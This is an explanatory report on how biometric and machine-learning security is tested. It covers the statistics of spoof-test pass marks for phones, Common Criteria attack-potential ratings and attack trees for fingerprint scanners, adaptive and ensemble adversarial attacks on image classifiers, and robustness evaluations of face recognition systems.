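Real tries are unlikely to be fully independent. At one extreme, a fake might always work for 7% of owners and never for the rest, so four more tries would leave the thief's chance of success at 7%. If all owners are equally vulnerable and each try is independent, the chance rises to 30% over five tries. Most fakes probably fall somewhere between. A thief who learns from each failure, perhaps by pressing harder or tilting a photo, could succeed more often than the formula predicts.

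### How many attacks a test needs

A small test can't distinguish a good phone from a mediocre one, even if every attack fails. If the true success rate of attacks were 7%, the chance of *n* independent attacks all failing would be 0.93ⁿ. This is 5.1% for 41 attacks and 4.7% for 42, so a laboratory needs 42 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 7%. At the same confidence, it needs 19 to show that the rate is below 15%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

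FIDO's 150 transactions per species are enough to show that the true success rate is below 7% if they all fail, but the rule allows ten successes. With ten, the measured rate is 6.7%, and the laboratory can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 11%. FIDO is more careful with accidental errors, for which the upper end of an 80% confidence interval has to be below the limit. For fakes, the laboratory compares the measured rate directly with the limit.

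Having to pass on all 14 species partly makes up for this. If every species has a true rate of 5%, each has about an 87% chance of ending up with ten successes or fewer, but the chance that all 14 do is only about 14%. With true rates of 3%, the chance of passing on all 14 rises to about 92%. FIDO expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit for this reason. The rule is less reliable at catching a single weakness, since a species with a true rate of 10% would still pass about one time in nine.

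Android requires at least ten people and ten tries per person. For a rate near 7%, 100 independent tries give a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a phone with a measured rate of 7% could have a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. Google recommends the same margin but lists 385 tries per person to reach it, which would take about 32 hours for ten people. The usual formula gives 385 as the total number of tries for a rate near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, so 385 per person is very cautious if the tries are independent.

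They often aren't, because repeated tries on one person tend to give the same result. If a laboratory attacks one owner's phone 42 times and fails every time, it has learned a lot about that owner and little about anyone else. A common formula for the number of independent tries that a test is worth is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the total number of tries, *m* is the number per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 150 tries on 15 people, the test gives as much information as 150 independent tries if ρ is 0, about 27 if ρ is 0.5, and 15 if ρ is 1.

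If a fake either always or never works against a given person, FIDO's limit of ten successes allows it to work against only one of the 15 people tested. All ten transactions against that person succeed and the other 140 fail, so the system passes at the 7% level. If the fake works against two people, the test records 20 successes and the system passes only at the 15% level. If the fake worked against 7% of all users, the chance that a test with 15 people included none of them would be 0.93¹⁵, or about 34%, and such a test would record no successes.

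Extra people therefore improve a test more than extra tries do. Android also advises testers to vary age, gender and ethnicity, because a system can perform much worse for some groups. The early FIDO Alliance draft already included a method for estimating accidental errors that accounts for repeated tries on the same person. The laboratory draws people at random from its own results, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's tries, and repeats this at least 1,000 times to see how much the error rate varies. The draft didn't require this method for fakes, and with only ten people it would have given a wide range of error rates.

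### Criticism of the 7% limit

Some people in the industry consider 7% far too high for a class that Google used to call "strong". In Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*, Frances Zelazny, head of the biometrics company Anonybit, calls the rate "very very high", and Jay Meier of the face recognition company FaceTec calls it "laughably bad". The article puts an acceptable rate closer to 1% and notes that Class 3 groups phones at 7% with those at 1% or lower. Many companies now let staff log in with their phones' built-in biometrics, so a phone that is easy to fool can expose an employer as well as the phone's owner.

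Both critics work for companies that sell biometric products, so they have an interest in making the built-in systems look weak. But stricter pass marks exist. According to iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*, the test laboratory allows no successful attacks at its first level, where testers have eight hours per subject or species. For the reasons above, passing doesn't prove that the true success rate of attacks is zero.

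Google replied that manufacturers choose which class to build, and that it strongly recommends they tell users the class and its risks. This doesn't explain why the top class allows 7% of fakes to succeed, but there are better arguments for tolerating some.

A thief has only a few tries and limited time. On Class 1 and Class 2 phones, Android requires the PIN, pattern or password after three incorrect attempts or four hours without use. On Class 3 phones, it can wait up to 72 hours before requiring it. FIDO assumes that a Level B fake can take up to a week to make, so a thief may run out of time unless the fake was made before the phone was stolen. The limit on tries helps less than it may seem to, because five tries can raise a fake's chance of success from 7% to 30%.

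The PIN itself is less reassuring. It stops a thief who has only a fake, but any thief who has watched the owner type it can use it to get in. Biometric Update therefore lists the PIN among the reasons companies may get less security than they expect.

Usability is a stronger argument, because a threshold that stops more fakes also refuses the owner more often. In one example in the ISO standard, one threshold accepts 41% of fakes and refuses 1% of genuine attempts, while another accepts no fakes but refuses 65% of genuine attempts. Since 2023 the standard has required testers to report the sum of the two rates, 42% and 65% here, so that a manufacturer can't advertise a low spoof acceptance rate without revealing how often the phone refuses its owner. The sum gives letting in a thief the same weight as refusing the owner once, so it isn't a good basis for choosing a threshold on a phone that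 approves payments.

Lowering Android's overall limit to 1% would solve only part of the problem, because that limit is an average across species of fake. With ten species, nine could have a rate of zero and the tenth a rate of 10%. A thief who knew about the tenth would then have a 41% chance of unlocking the phone in five independent tries. If Google instead made its recommended limit of 7% for each species compulsory, that chance would be at most 30%.

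## Rating attacks by the effort they take

Phone tests sort fakes into easier and harder levels, but whether a phone passes depends on how often the fakes work. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test security products and national bodies certify them, the manufacturer instead states how capable an attacker its product can withstand. The product fails if the laboratory finds any attack that such an attacker could carry out successfully. Attacks that require a more capable attacker are out of scope.

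### Five factors and a total

Evaluators rate an attacker's capability as an attack potential, which measures effort. The Morphing Attack Potential used for passport photos measures success instead. *CEM:2022* (2022), the Common Criteria handbook for evaluators, assigns points for five factors. The table shows the lowest and highest levels of each.

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
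| Time | a day or less: 0 | over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | no special skill: 0 | experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public information: 0 | secrets known to a few individuals: 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited: 0 | a month or more, or at least 100 samples: 10 |
| Equipment | easy to obtain: 0 | several custom-made or restricted kinds: 9 |

The evaluator adds up the points. An attack worth 0 to 9 points requires Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, and 20 to 24 High. An attack worth 25 points or more is Beyond High, and even the strictest certificate doesn't cover it.

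A product certified against Moderate attackers must resist every attack rated up to 19 points. It still passes if a 20-point attack defeats it, and the weakness counts as a residual vulnerability. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators don't have to test for weaknesses beyond the stated level.

A laboratory can show only that the attacks it tried have failed, not that a system would resist every attack. This is true at the lowest levels of evaluation, where evaluators mostly search public information for known weaknesses, and at the highest, where they work methodically through the design documents.

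Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011) applies the point system to fingerprint scanners. In one example, the scanner has highly effective liveness detection (a check that the finger is real), and the attacker already has a mould of the victim's finger. The guidance rates two phases separately. Identification means working out the attack and proving that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another scanner of the same kind, which a different person may do by following instructions.

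| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | under a month: 4 | under a day: 0 |
| Expertise | proficient: 3 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | slightly below "sensitive": 5 | public: 0 |
| Access to the product | slightly below "difficult": 6 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **4** |

The attacker needs up to a month to find a fake that this scanner accepts, but less than a day to use the method again. Both phases require someone with experience making fakes. The first also requires inside information about the liveness detection, and the scanner is hard to get because the manufacturer sells only to institutions. In the second, the attacker may need several tries while staff keep some watch. The materials are ordinary, so equipment adds no points to the rating.

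The total is 22. That would count as High in the handbook's table, but the fingerprint guidance adds the scores from two phases and sets higher bands, in which 20 to 27 points is only Enhanced-Basic. This scanner therefore qualifies as resistant to Basic attackers, the lowest level. The same attack scores 10 with less effective liveness detection and 1 with none, both too low for the scanner to qualify at any level.

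Protections around the scanner can also raise an attack's rating. Suppose an attacker feeds other people's fingerprint images into the system behind the sensor, and the false accept rate is 0.1%. The attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average, which take under an hour at three seconds each. If the account locks for an hour after every three tries, and the attacker can reach the device only a third of the time, the attack takes about 39 days, according to the guidance's estimate. The extra time raises the total from 24 points to 31, or from Enhanced-Basic to Moderate.

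### The easiest route sets the rating

A system usually has several weak points, and some attacks take several steps. In *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, Henniger, Scheuermann and Kniess organise the possible attacks in an attack tree. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below it divide the ways of achieving it into steps small enough to rate.

Two rules determine how ratings combine going up the tree. If an attacker has to complete several steps, the combined rating is that of the hardest step. If any one of several attacks is enough, the combined rating is that of the easiest, because the attacker can choose it.

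Henniger and colleagues gave these ratings for a fingerprint system, using a table much like the handbook's:

| Step or attack | Points | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a usable print from a surface | 14 | Moderate |
| Make a fake from an image of the print | 8 | Basic |
| Get past liveness detection | 22 | High |
| Find a real finger that happens to match | 14–20 | Moderate to High |

The first three steps belong to one attack and must all succeed, so using a fake rates 22. The fourth is an attack by itself. If it rates 16, the rating for the whole system is

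$$\min\big(\max(14,\,8,\,22),\;16\big) = 16$$

Without liveness detection, the fake would rate 14 and would set the system's rating instead.

The points for finding a matching finger come almost entirely from the time it takes. Rearranging the earlier formula for independent tries gives the number of people an attacker must try to impersonate for a 95% chance of success:

$$N = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \mathrm{FAR})}$$

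For a false accept rate of 0.05%, *N* is about 5,990. This attack succeeds in only about one attempt in 2,000, whereas a good fake might work almost every time. But it rates at most 20 points, below the 22 for a fake, so it sets the system's rating. Better liveness detection wouldn't raise that rating. The designer would have to lower the false accept rate, and even that would help only up to 20 points.

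The strongest known attack, meaning the one with the highest success rate, can therefore be irrelevant to the certificate. This is somewhat reasonable, because more people can carry out an easy attack than a hard one. The success rate still matters indirectly, since an unreliable attack takes more tries and so more time or access.

The rule for combined steps is cruder. Rating the fake as a single attack, with the highest points from any step for each factor, gives 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 10 for access and 4 for equipment. The total is 31, which is Beyond High, compared with 22 under the tree's rule. So the tree underestimates the effort when different steps are hard for different reasons. In this example the system's rating stays the same, because finding a matching finger is easier either way. According to Common Criteria, the opposite error is also possible, because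 one weakness can make another easier to exploit, and the combination may then deserve a lower rating than its parts.

Leaving an attack out of an attack tree can distort a system's rating more than scoring one wrongly. Henniger and colleagues did not rate attacks that use the victim's own finger or reuse a print left on the sensor. The Common Criteria fingerprint guidance gives reusing a print zero points on a simple scanner without countermeasures. If that attack is possible, the whole system rates zero, however hard the other attacks are.

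The two documents also disagree about whether to count the effort of lifting the fingerprint. Henniger and colleagues count it, and it is the hardest part of using a fake when there is no liveness detection. The guidance treats fingerprints as public information and leaves this step out, because the effort depends on circumstances unrelated to the scanner. Without that step, a fake rates 8 points instead of 14. Under the handbook's table, a scanner that falls to a 14-point attack can still qualify as resistant to Enhanced-Basic attackers, but falling to an 8-point attack rules out any resistance rating. The guidance is closer to Kerckhoffs's principle and seems the safer choice.

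### The golden fake

Effort ratings also change what a tester should look for. In *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a report for the European research project BEAT, Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) point out that a system may recognise 99% of all fakes and still fail to withstand an attack, because the remaining 1% may include a "golden fake" that breaks the system within very few attempts for almost any victim.

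Suppose there are 100 recipes for a fake finger, and one of them always defeats a certain scanner while the other 99 never do. A laboratory that tries all 100 equally often will measure a detection rate of 99%. A laboratory that picks 14 at random, the number of recipes (or "species") in FIDO's phone tests, has an 86% chance of missing the one that works and recording no successful attacks. Reporting a separate rate for each recipe reveals the weakness only if the laboratory happens to make the fake that works.

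An attacker can keep trying recipes for a fake fingerprint until one works. If the scanner is on sale, they can do this on their own copy, where a lockout on the victim's device won't interrupt them. The fingerprint guidance describes a scanner whose liveness detection repels over 80% of attempts with fakes. It rates the attack at only 5 points, for up to two weeks' work by a proficient person. Repeating the attack adds no points, so this detector delays the first success but adds almost no difficulty afterwards.

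To measure an error rate, a tester fixes a set of fakes in advance and counts how many succeed. A tester searching for a reliable break instead changes the fakes in response to each result and can stop after finding one that works dependably. Neither test can replace the other, because a system with a low error rate may still have a reliable break, and finding that break doesn't show how the system handles ordinary fakes.

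ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) separates functional testing from vulnerability assessment. Its third part, ISO/IEC 19989-3, adapts the Common Criteria to presentation attacks. Its ATE activities cover functional tests, with minimum test sizes and maximum error rates. In its AVA activities, which cover vulnerability assessment, evaluators try variations of the fakes and rate any weakness by attack potential. The testing standard behind the phone schemes, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only functional testing and places vulnerability assessment outside its scope (ISO/IEC, 2023).

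Not every Common Criteria certificate involves such a search. BSI's *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile based on Organisational Security Policies* (2009), a set of requirements from Germany's federal information security office, omits the vulnerability assessment. It is meant for buyers who only need to know that a detector recognises known fakes, and attackers who try new ones are deliberately outside its scope. In most cases, BSI recommends a companion profile that covers threats.

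For devices that people unlock with a face or finger, BIO-iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2021) makes tests with fake faces or fingers optional. A buyer who cares about these attacks therefore has to find out which requirements a certificate covers. The document also assumes that the biometric check doesn't protect security-sensitive services, although Android allows phones with Class 3 biometrics to use them to approve payments.

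### How much judgement a rating contains

The Common Criteria handbook describes the points as "not mathematically proven" and allows adjustments for different technologies. In slides on their method, Henniger and colleagues asked for guidelines on what makes someone "proficient" or "expert", and on which equipment counts as "standard".

Two careful raters can score equipment differently. Henniger and colleagues gave 4 points for the specialised equipment needed to make a fake from an image. The fingerprint guidance gives none, because an attacker can order the difficult part from a company. A difference of four points can change an attack's rating from Moderate, at 18 points, to High, at 22.

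Evaluators can also rate the same attack for different attackers. Tekampe and colleagues compare an unskilled person who needs a long time to prepare a fake with a proficient person who needs a day. Under the handbook's point system, an unskilled attacker who takes a month would get 4 points for time and 0 for expertise, while the proficient attacker would get 0 for time and 3 for expertise. Tekampe and colleagues would use the lower total, 3, because attackers tend to choose the easiest method. An evaluator who doesn't think of the proficient attacker will overrate the effort the attack takes.

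Totals from different tables aren't comparable either. A product whose easiest successful attack scores 22 points resists Moderate attackers under the handbook's table, Enhanced-Basic attackers under a table for smartcards, and only Basic attackers under the fingerprint guidance. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack-rating experts at an industry standards body, complains that people apply the smartcard method to products it was never meant for. The method concentrates on physical attacks, while remote attacks usually matter more for connected devices.

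### Ratings fall as methods and tools spread

An accurate rating can go out of date once someone publishes the attack. Most of the points in the Common Criteria fingerprint examples come from the identification phase, and the guidance warns that they apply to attacks nobody has published yet.

| Attack on a fingerprint scanner | Identification | Exploitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake from a mould, no liveness detection | 1 | 0 | 1 |
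| Fake from an image, detector repels over 80% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Fake from a mould, effective detector | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fake from a mould, highly effective detector | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Fake from a stolen minutiae record, no liveness detection | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The last attack is rated 19 points for more than six months spent writing software and 6 for expert skill. If the expert gave the software away, along with instructions for making the fake, the next attacker would need neither the time nor the skill. The rating could drop from 25 to almost nothing without any change to the scanner. The highly effective detector's rating would drop from 22 points to about 4.

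AI tools may speed up this decline by reducing the time and skill an attack needs. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, cites a 2026 Google estimate that the average time to exploit a newly disclosed software flaw has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically begin before a patch exists. The average alone doesn't measure how much AI contributed to this fall.

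The evidence on skill is less exact. According to TechRadar's *AI tools have made vulnerability exploitation faster and easier*, AI coding tools can turn a written description of a flaw into a working attack, so a person no longer needs deep technical skills. Risk models had relied on the delay between the description and the attack. The security firm Flashpoint is more cautious, warning that less skilled attackers may be able to use more advanced tools, SecurityBrief UK reports.

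These changes could greatly lower an attack's rating under a points system. Henniger and colleagues gave 22 points for getting past liveness detection: 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 7 for knowledge, 1 for access and 4 for equipment. If an AI tool cut the time from a month to a week and allowed a proficient person to do an expert's work, the total would fall to 16, and the rating would drop from High to Moderate. If the tool could also uncover the detector's secrets by analysing its software, the 7 points for knowledge would go too, leaving 9 points and a rating of Basic.

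This case is hypothetical, and the 2026 reports concern software flaws, not fake fingers. An attacker still has to make a physical object and try it on a sensor, which probably limits how much time AI can save. In slides from May 2026, O'Donoghue lists agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) as a "new topic" under the time factor, but proposes no new points for it.

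## Image classifiers tested against many attacks

The Common Criteria limit the attacker's effort, but researchers who test image classifiers usually ignore effort and limit how much the attacker may change an image. This limit defines the worst case mathematically and exactly, although testers can rarely calculate that worst case.

### The worst change within a fixed size

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. Typically, the attacker starts with a photograph that the classifier gets right and alters the pixels so slightly that a person would still see the same object. A common limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, meaning that the attacker may change each pixel's red, green and blue values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

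Carlini and colleagues describe the usual way to measure the worst case:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{x' :\, d(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)$$

In this formula, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the classifier. The attacker replaces *x* with an altered image *x′*, and the size of the change, *d*, can't exceed the limit ε. The loss *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of images on which the attacker can cause a mistake. The remaining share is the classifier's robust accuracy. As with worst-case morphs, the definition doesn't specify a particular attack.

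Testers can't try every allowed change to an image. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with up to 17 options for each value there are roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions. Testers therefore use an attack to search for a version that the classifier gets wrong. The most common attack, projected gradient descent, uses the classifier's inner workings to calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats these steps many times.

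An image is vulnerable if an attack finds an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, but if the attack finds none, a better one might still succeed. A test in which the attack fails on 70% of images therefore shows only that robust accuracy is 70% or less. Weaker attacks miss more of the vulnerable images, so they overestimate robust accuracy by more.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

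Some defences score well because they make successful attacks harder to find, even though the images remain just as vulnerable. One example is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a neural network and sets the others to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and its gradient no longer helps to find an attack.

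K-winners-take-all had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, when combined with adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. Adding k-winners-take-all had made adversarial training less effective than it would have been alone.

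Another defence tried to detect attacks by adding random noise to each image and checking how much the classifier's scores changed. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images with unusual scores, such as extremely high confidence in the wrong answer. They altered each image until its scores resembled those of an ordinary image from another category, while allowing for the noise. The detector caught none of these attacks.

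Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adjusted it to their own. No single attack would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

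The result shows that even a sincere attempt at an adaptive attack can miss a serious weakness. It doesn't show that every published defence fails, because the thirteen defences were picked to illustrate different ideas. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack to testing a model on data that its designer has not used before. If the designer then changes the defence, the attack has to account for the new version.

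### Four attacks on every image

An automatic test can catch many weak defences, even if it cannot replace an adaptive attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two follow gradients but use different measures of loss. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and the fourth changes randomly chosen squares of the image without using gradients. AutoAttack counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

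Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 classifiers that don't use randomness. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight.

The table shows robust accuracy for four of the 49 classifiers, all tested on CIFAR-10. Classifier A uses adversarial training with extra data, and classifier C uses k-winners-take-all.

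| Classifier | First gradient attack | Second gradient attack | Smallest change | Random squares | Any of the four | Designers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| B | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| C | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| D | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

The strongest attack on one classifier can be useless against another. The attack that searches for the smallest change reduced classifier D's accuracy to zero but didn't fool classifier C on any additional images. A tester who had used only the first gradient attack would have ranked D, the worst of the four classifiers, as the best.

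Counting image by image added much less. The combined figure was never more than about 2.2 points below that of the best single attack on any of the 49 classifiers. Carlini and colleagues also observed that the two figures are often close. Most of the benefit came from having at least one attack that worked well against each classifier.

Counting image by image, as Carlini and colleagues advise, also makes defences easier to compare. Otherwise a designer may find that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, with no way to choose between them. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, warned that reporting only the best single attack can in principle understate the true error by almost 100 percentage points. Suppose a tester has 100 attacks, each of which fools the classifier on a different 1% of images. The best single attack succeeds on only 1% of images,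 but an attacker who can choose among all 100 succeeds on every image.

AutoAttack can also miss weaknesses. It left the k-winners-take-all defence with 18.5% robust accuracy, while the adaptive attack left a similar version with almost none. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but AutoAttack became a standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defended models by that year. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which can reflect results from stronger attacks.

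In November 2026, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* criticised a different part of the standard test. The formula takes the worst change for each image but then averages over images. A robust accuracy of 90% therefore doesn't measure how easily the other 10% fail. Some might fail only under the full permitted change, and others after a change far too small to notice. The paper proposes audits that search for the most vulnerable images and treat a failure as more severe if it takes a smaller change. Wolf attacks similarly replace an average over inputs with a search for the worst one.

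### Several kinds of change at once

A limit on how much each colour value can change leaves out many other attacks, such as altering a few pixels a lot or rotating the whole image slightly. Tramèr and Boneh examined whether one classifier could resist several kinds of change.

They first analysed a simplified problem in which a classifier sorts examples into two groups using one strong clue and many weak ones, which are unreliable individually but useful together. An attacker who can change every clue slightly can make the weak clues together indicate the wrong group, but can hardly affect the strong one. An attacker who can make one large change can reverse the strong clue, but can't do much to the weak ones as a group. A classifier is therefore vulnerable to the first attacker if it relies on the weak clues, and to the second if it relies on the strong one.

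Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in this problem, no classifier can average less than 50% error against the two attackers, which is the error rate it would get by always giving the same answer. Photographs contain far more information than the inputs in this problem, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for them.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the conflict was milder. A classifier trained against small changes to every pixel was 71.0% accurate against those changes. Its accuracy fell to 8.7% when the attacker could instead choose a rotation and shift for each image. Training against both kinds of change raised this to 65.7%.

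The conflict also appeared when the second kind of change was concentrated on fewer pixels. A classifier trained against both kinds reached 61.1% accuracy, while separate classifiers, each trained and tested on one kind, reached 71.0% and 66.2%. Without the conflict, a single classifier could have reached 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either kind. Across the experiments, training against several kinds of change usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training against one. Training time also grew in proportion to the number of kinds.

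Even then, an attacker could succeed more often by combining the changes, as Tramèr and Boneh had proved for a simple classifier. Combining a smaller pixel change with a smaller rotation and shift lowered robust accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same kind of combination lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%.

Adversarial training can make a classifier look more robust than it is, as k-winners-take-all does. Tramèr and Boneh used gradient attacks to train a digit classifier against three kinds of pixel change. It appeared to resist all three, but attacks that didn't rely on gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%. Training had masked the gradients for two of the three kinds, so the attacks used in training no longer found the classifier's mistakes.

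### Attacks the designer did not expect

Training against a list of changes can't directly cover changes missing from the list. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels in their adverts to defeat ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

Kang and colleagues trained classifiers against one kind of change and tested them against six others. These included artificial fog and snow, warping, and changes to the frequencies that a compressed image stores. They used an optimiser to set the details, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to cause as many errors as possible.

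Each classifier's score is relative to the best classifier trained in the study against the same attack. A score of 100 means that the two did equally well. The table shows results for classifiers trained against changes to every pixel, with increasingly high limits on the 0–255 scale.

| Change allowed in training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against the same kind of change | Average score against six other kinds |
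|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training against the known attack also helped against the others. But raising the limit on the change to each value from 4 to 16 improved the score against the known attack by 17 points and lowered the average against the other six by about five. Kang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had adapted too closely to the known attack. Training with a limit on the total change to the image did better, but the best average was still only 50.7.

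As in the phone tests, an average of this kind could hide a serious weakness to one of the six attacks.

In a later version of this work, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced eighteen new attacks and used them to look for defences that cope better with attacks designers did not foresee. Even with a larger collection, designers can train against an attack once researchers publish it, so Kang and colleagues asked them not to train on the test attacks. Real attackers can prevent such training by keeping a new method secret.

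### Face recognition and the attacker's knowledge

The same methods can attack face recognition. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 ordinary face models, nine models with defences and two commercial services. The most accurate models were not much more robust than the others. Adversarial training was the strongest defence, but it reduced accuracy on unaltered faces and required a lot of computation.

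Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *FaceSec*, organised their tests as a grid with four dimensions:

- **Type of change:** slight noise across the whole image, coloured glasses frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a coloured grid.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows the model's training data, its network design, both or neither.
- **Goal:** the attacker wants to avoid recognition or to impersonate someone else.
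- **Capability:** the attacker makes a separate pattern for each photo or one pattern that works on many.

The table shows how often attackers avoided recognition by a system based on the FaceNet network. The system had to identify 100 people who were in its training data. Attackers without full knowledge of the system built substitute models and hoped that attacks on these would also work on the real system.

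| Type of change | No knowledge | Training data only | Network design only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise across the image | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Glasses frames | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| Stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| Face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |

Attackers with full knowledge succeeded at least 94% of the time against all five systems that Tong and colleagues tested in this way, while the success rates for attackers with no knowledge ranged from 0% to 87%. A test that assumes full knowledge would therefore find almost no difference between stickers and noise, or between one system and another.

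Knowing the network design usually helped attackers much more than knowing the training data. An operator who could keep only one of them secret would therefore do better to hide the design. But the design is hard to keep secret, because many systems use well-known networks and an attacker could try several.

The results also depended on how the system used the network. Most real verification systems compare a new photo with a stored reference instead of choosing from a list of people they saw in training. On two systems that compare photos this way, an attacker with no knowledge did better with all three accessories and worse with noise. Stickers succeeded 56% of the time against the one based on a network called VGGFace, compared with 5% when the system chose from a fixed list.

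A single mask pattern could also work for many people. When Tong and colleagues designed one pattern for 20 photos at a time, the mask succeeded between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the system, while noise succeeded at most 21% of the time. A group that wanted one design for all its members would therefore probably choose the mask, even though the two attacks looked almost equally strong when tailored to each photo.

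Tong and colleagues then retrained the five systems with a defence that others had developed against patterned glasses. Its effectiveness varied widely by network and accessory. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the systems. On FaceNet, the defence reduced the success of masks from 100% to 24%, but it was much less effective against glasses and stickers.

Software added the accessories to digital images, and each test used only about 100 photos. A printed mask would have to work under changing light and at different angles, so it might succeed less often.

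### The 2025 face recognition challenge

Repeating a full grid of attacks for every new version of a system takes a long time. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) proposes a fixed set of altered faces chosen because they tend to fool many systems. Testing with this set is more than 200 times faster than searching for new attacks, and the results agree well with those of slower methods. The tester can use a secret number to vary the selection, which stops developers from tuning their systems to the test images.

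Such a set can help an operator compare versions of a system, but it doesn't reveal the worst case for any of them. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best attacks carried over from another model typically succeed less than half the time.

A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics, described by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, also used attacks made on a substitute model. Entrants received examples of ten attacks, and the organizers then tested their systems on four, three of which were not among the ten. Two of the four used gradients. The other two were much cruder. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupted the most important part of each pixel value.

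The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the two best entries in the part of the contest for attack-resistant face recognition.

| Attack | Attacker's goal | Winner | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black grid | Avoid recognition | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Corrupted pixel values | Avoid recognition | 81.8% | 99.95% |
| Gradient attack in patches | Avoid recognition | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Gradient attack at several scales | Avoid recognition | 14.0% | 20.8% |
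| Gradient attack in patches | Impersonate someone | 19.8% | 13.9% |
| Gradient attack at several scales | Impersonate someone | 6.1% | 10.9% |

The two crude attacks did the most damage, although they needed no knowledge of any face model. The winner's average attack success rate was 30.8%, even though one attack worked more than 80% of the time. The organisers did not use the crude attacks for impersonation, and a black grid probably would not make one person look like another. These attacks are therefore a greater danger to a system that searches for people on a watch list than to one that unlocks a phone.

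Another part of the contest tested software that detects altered images. One detector rated an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one about 99% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time when the alteration was a black grid. A person would notice the grid immediately, so this weakness matters most where no one checks the images.

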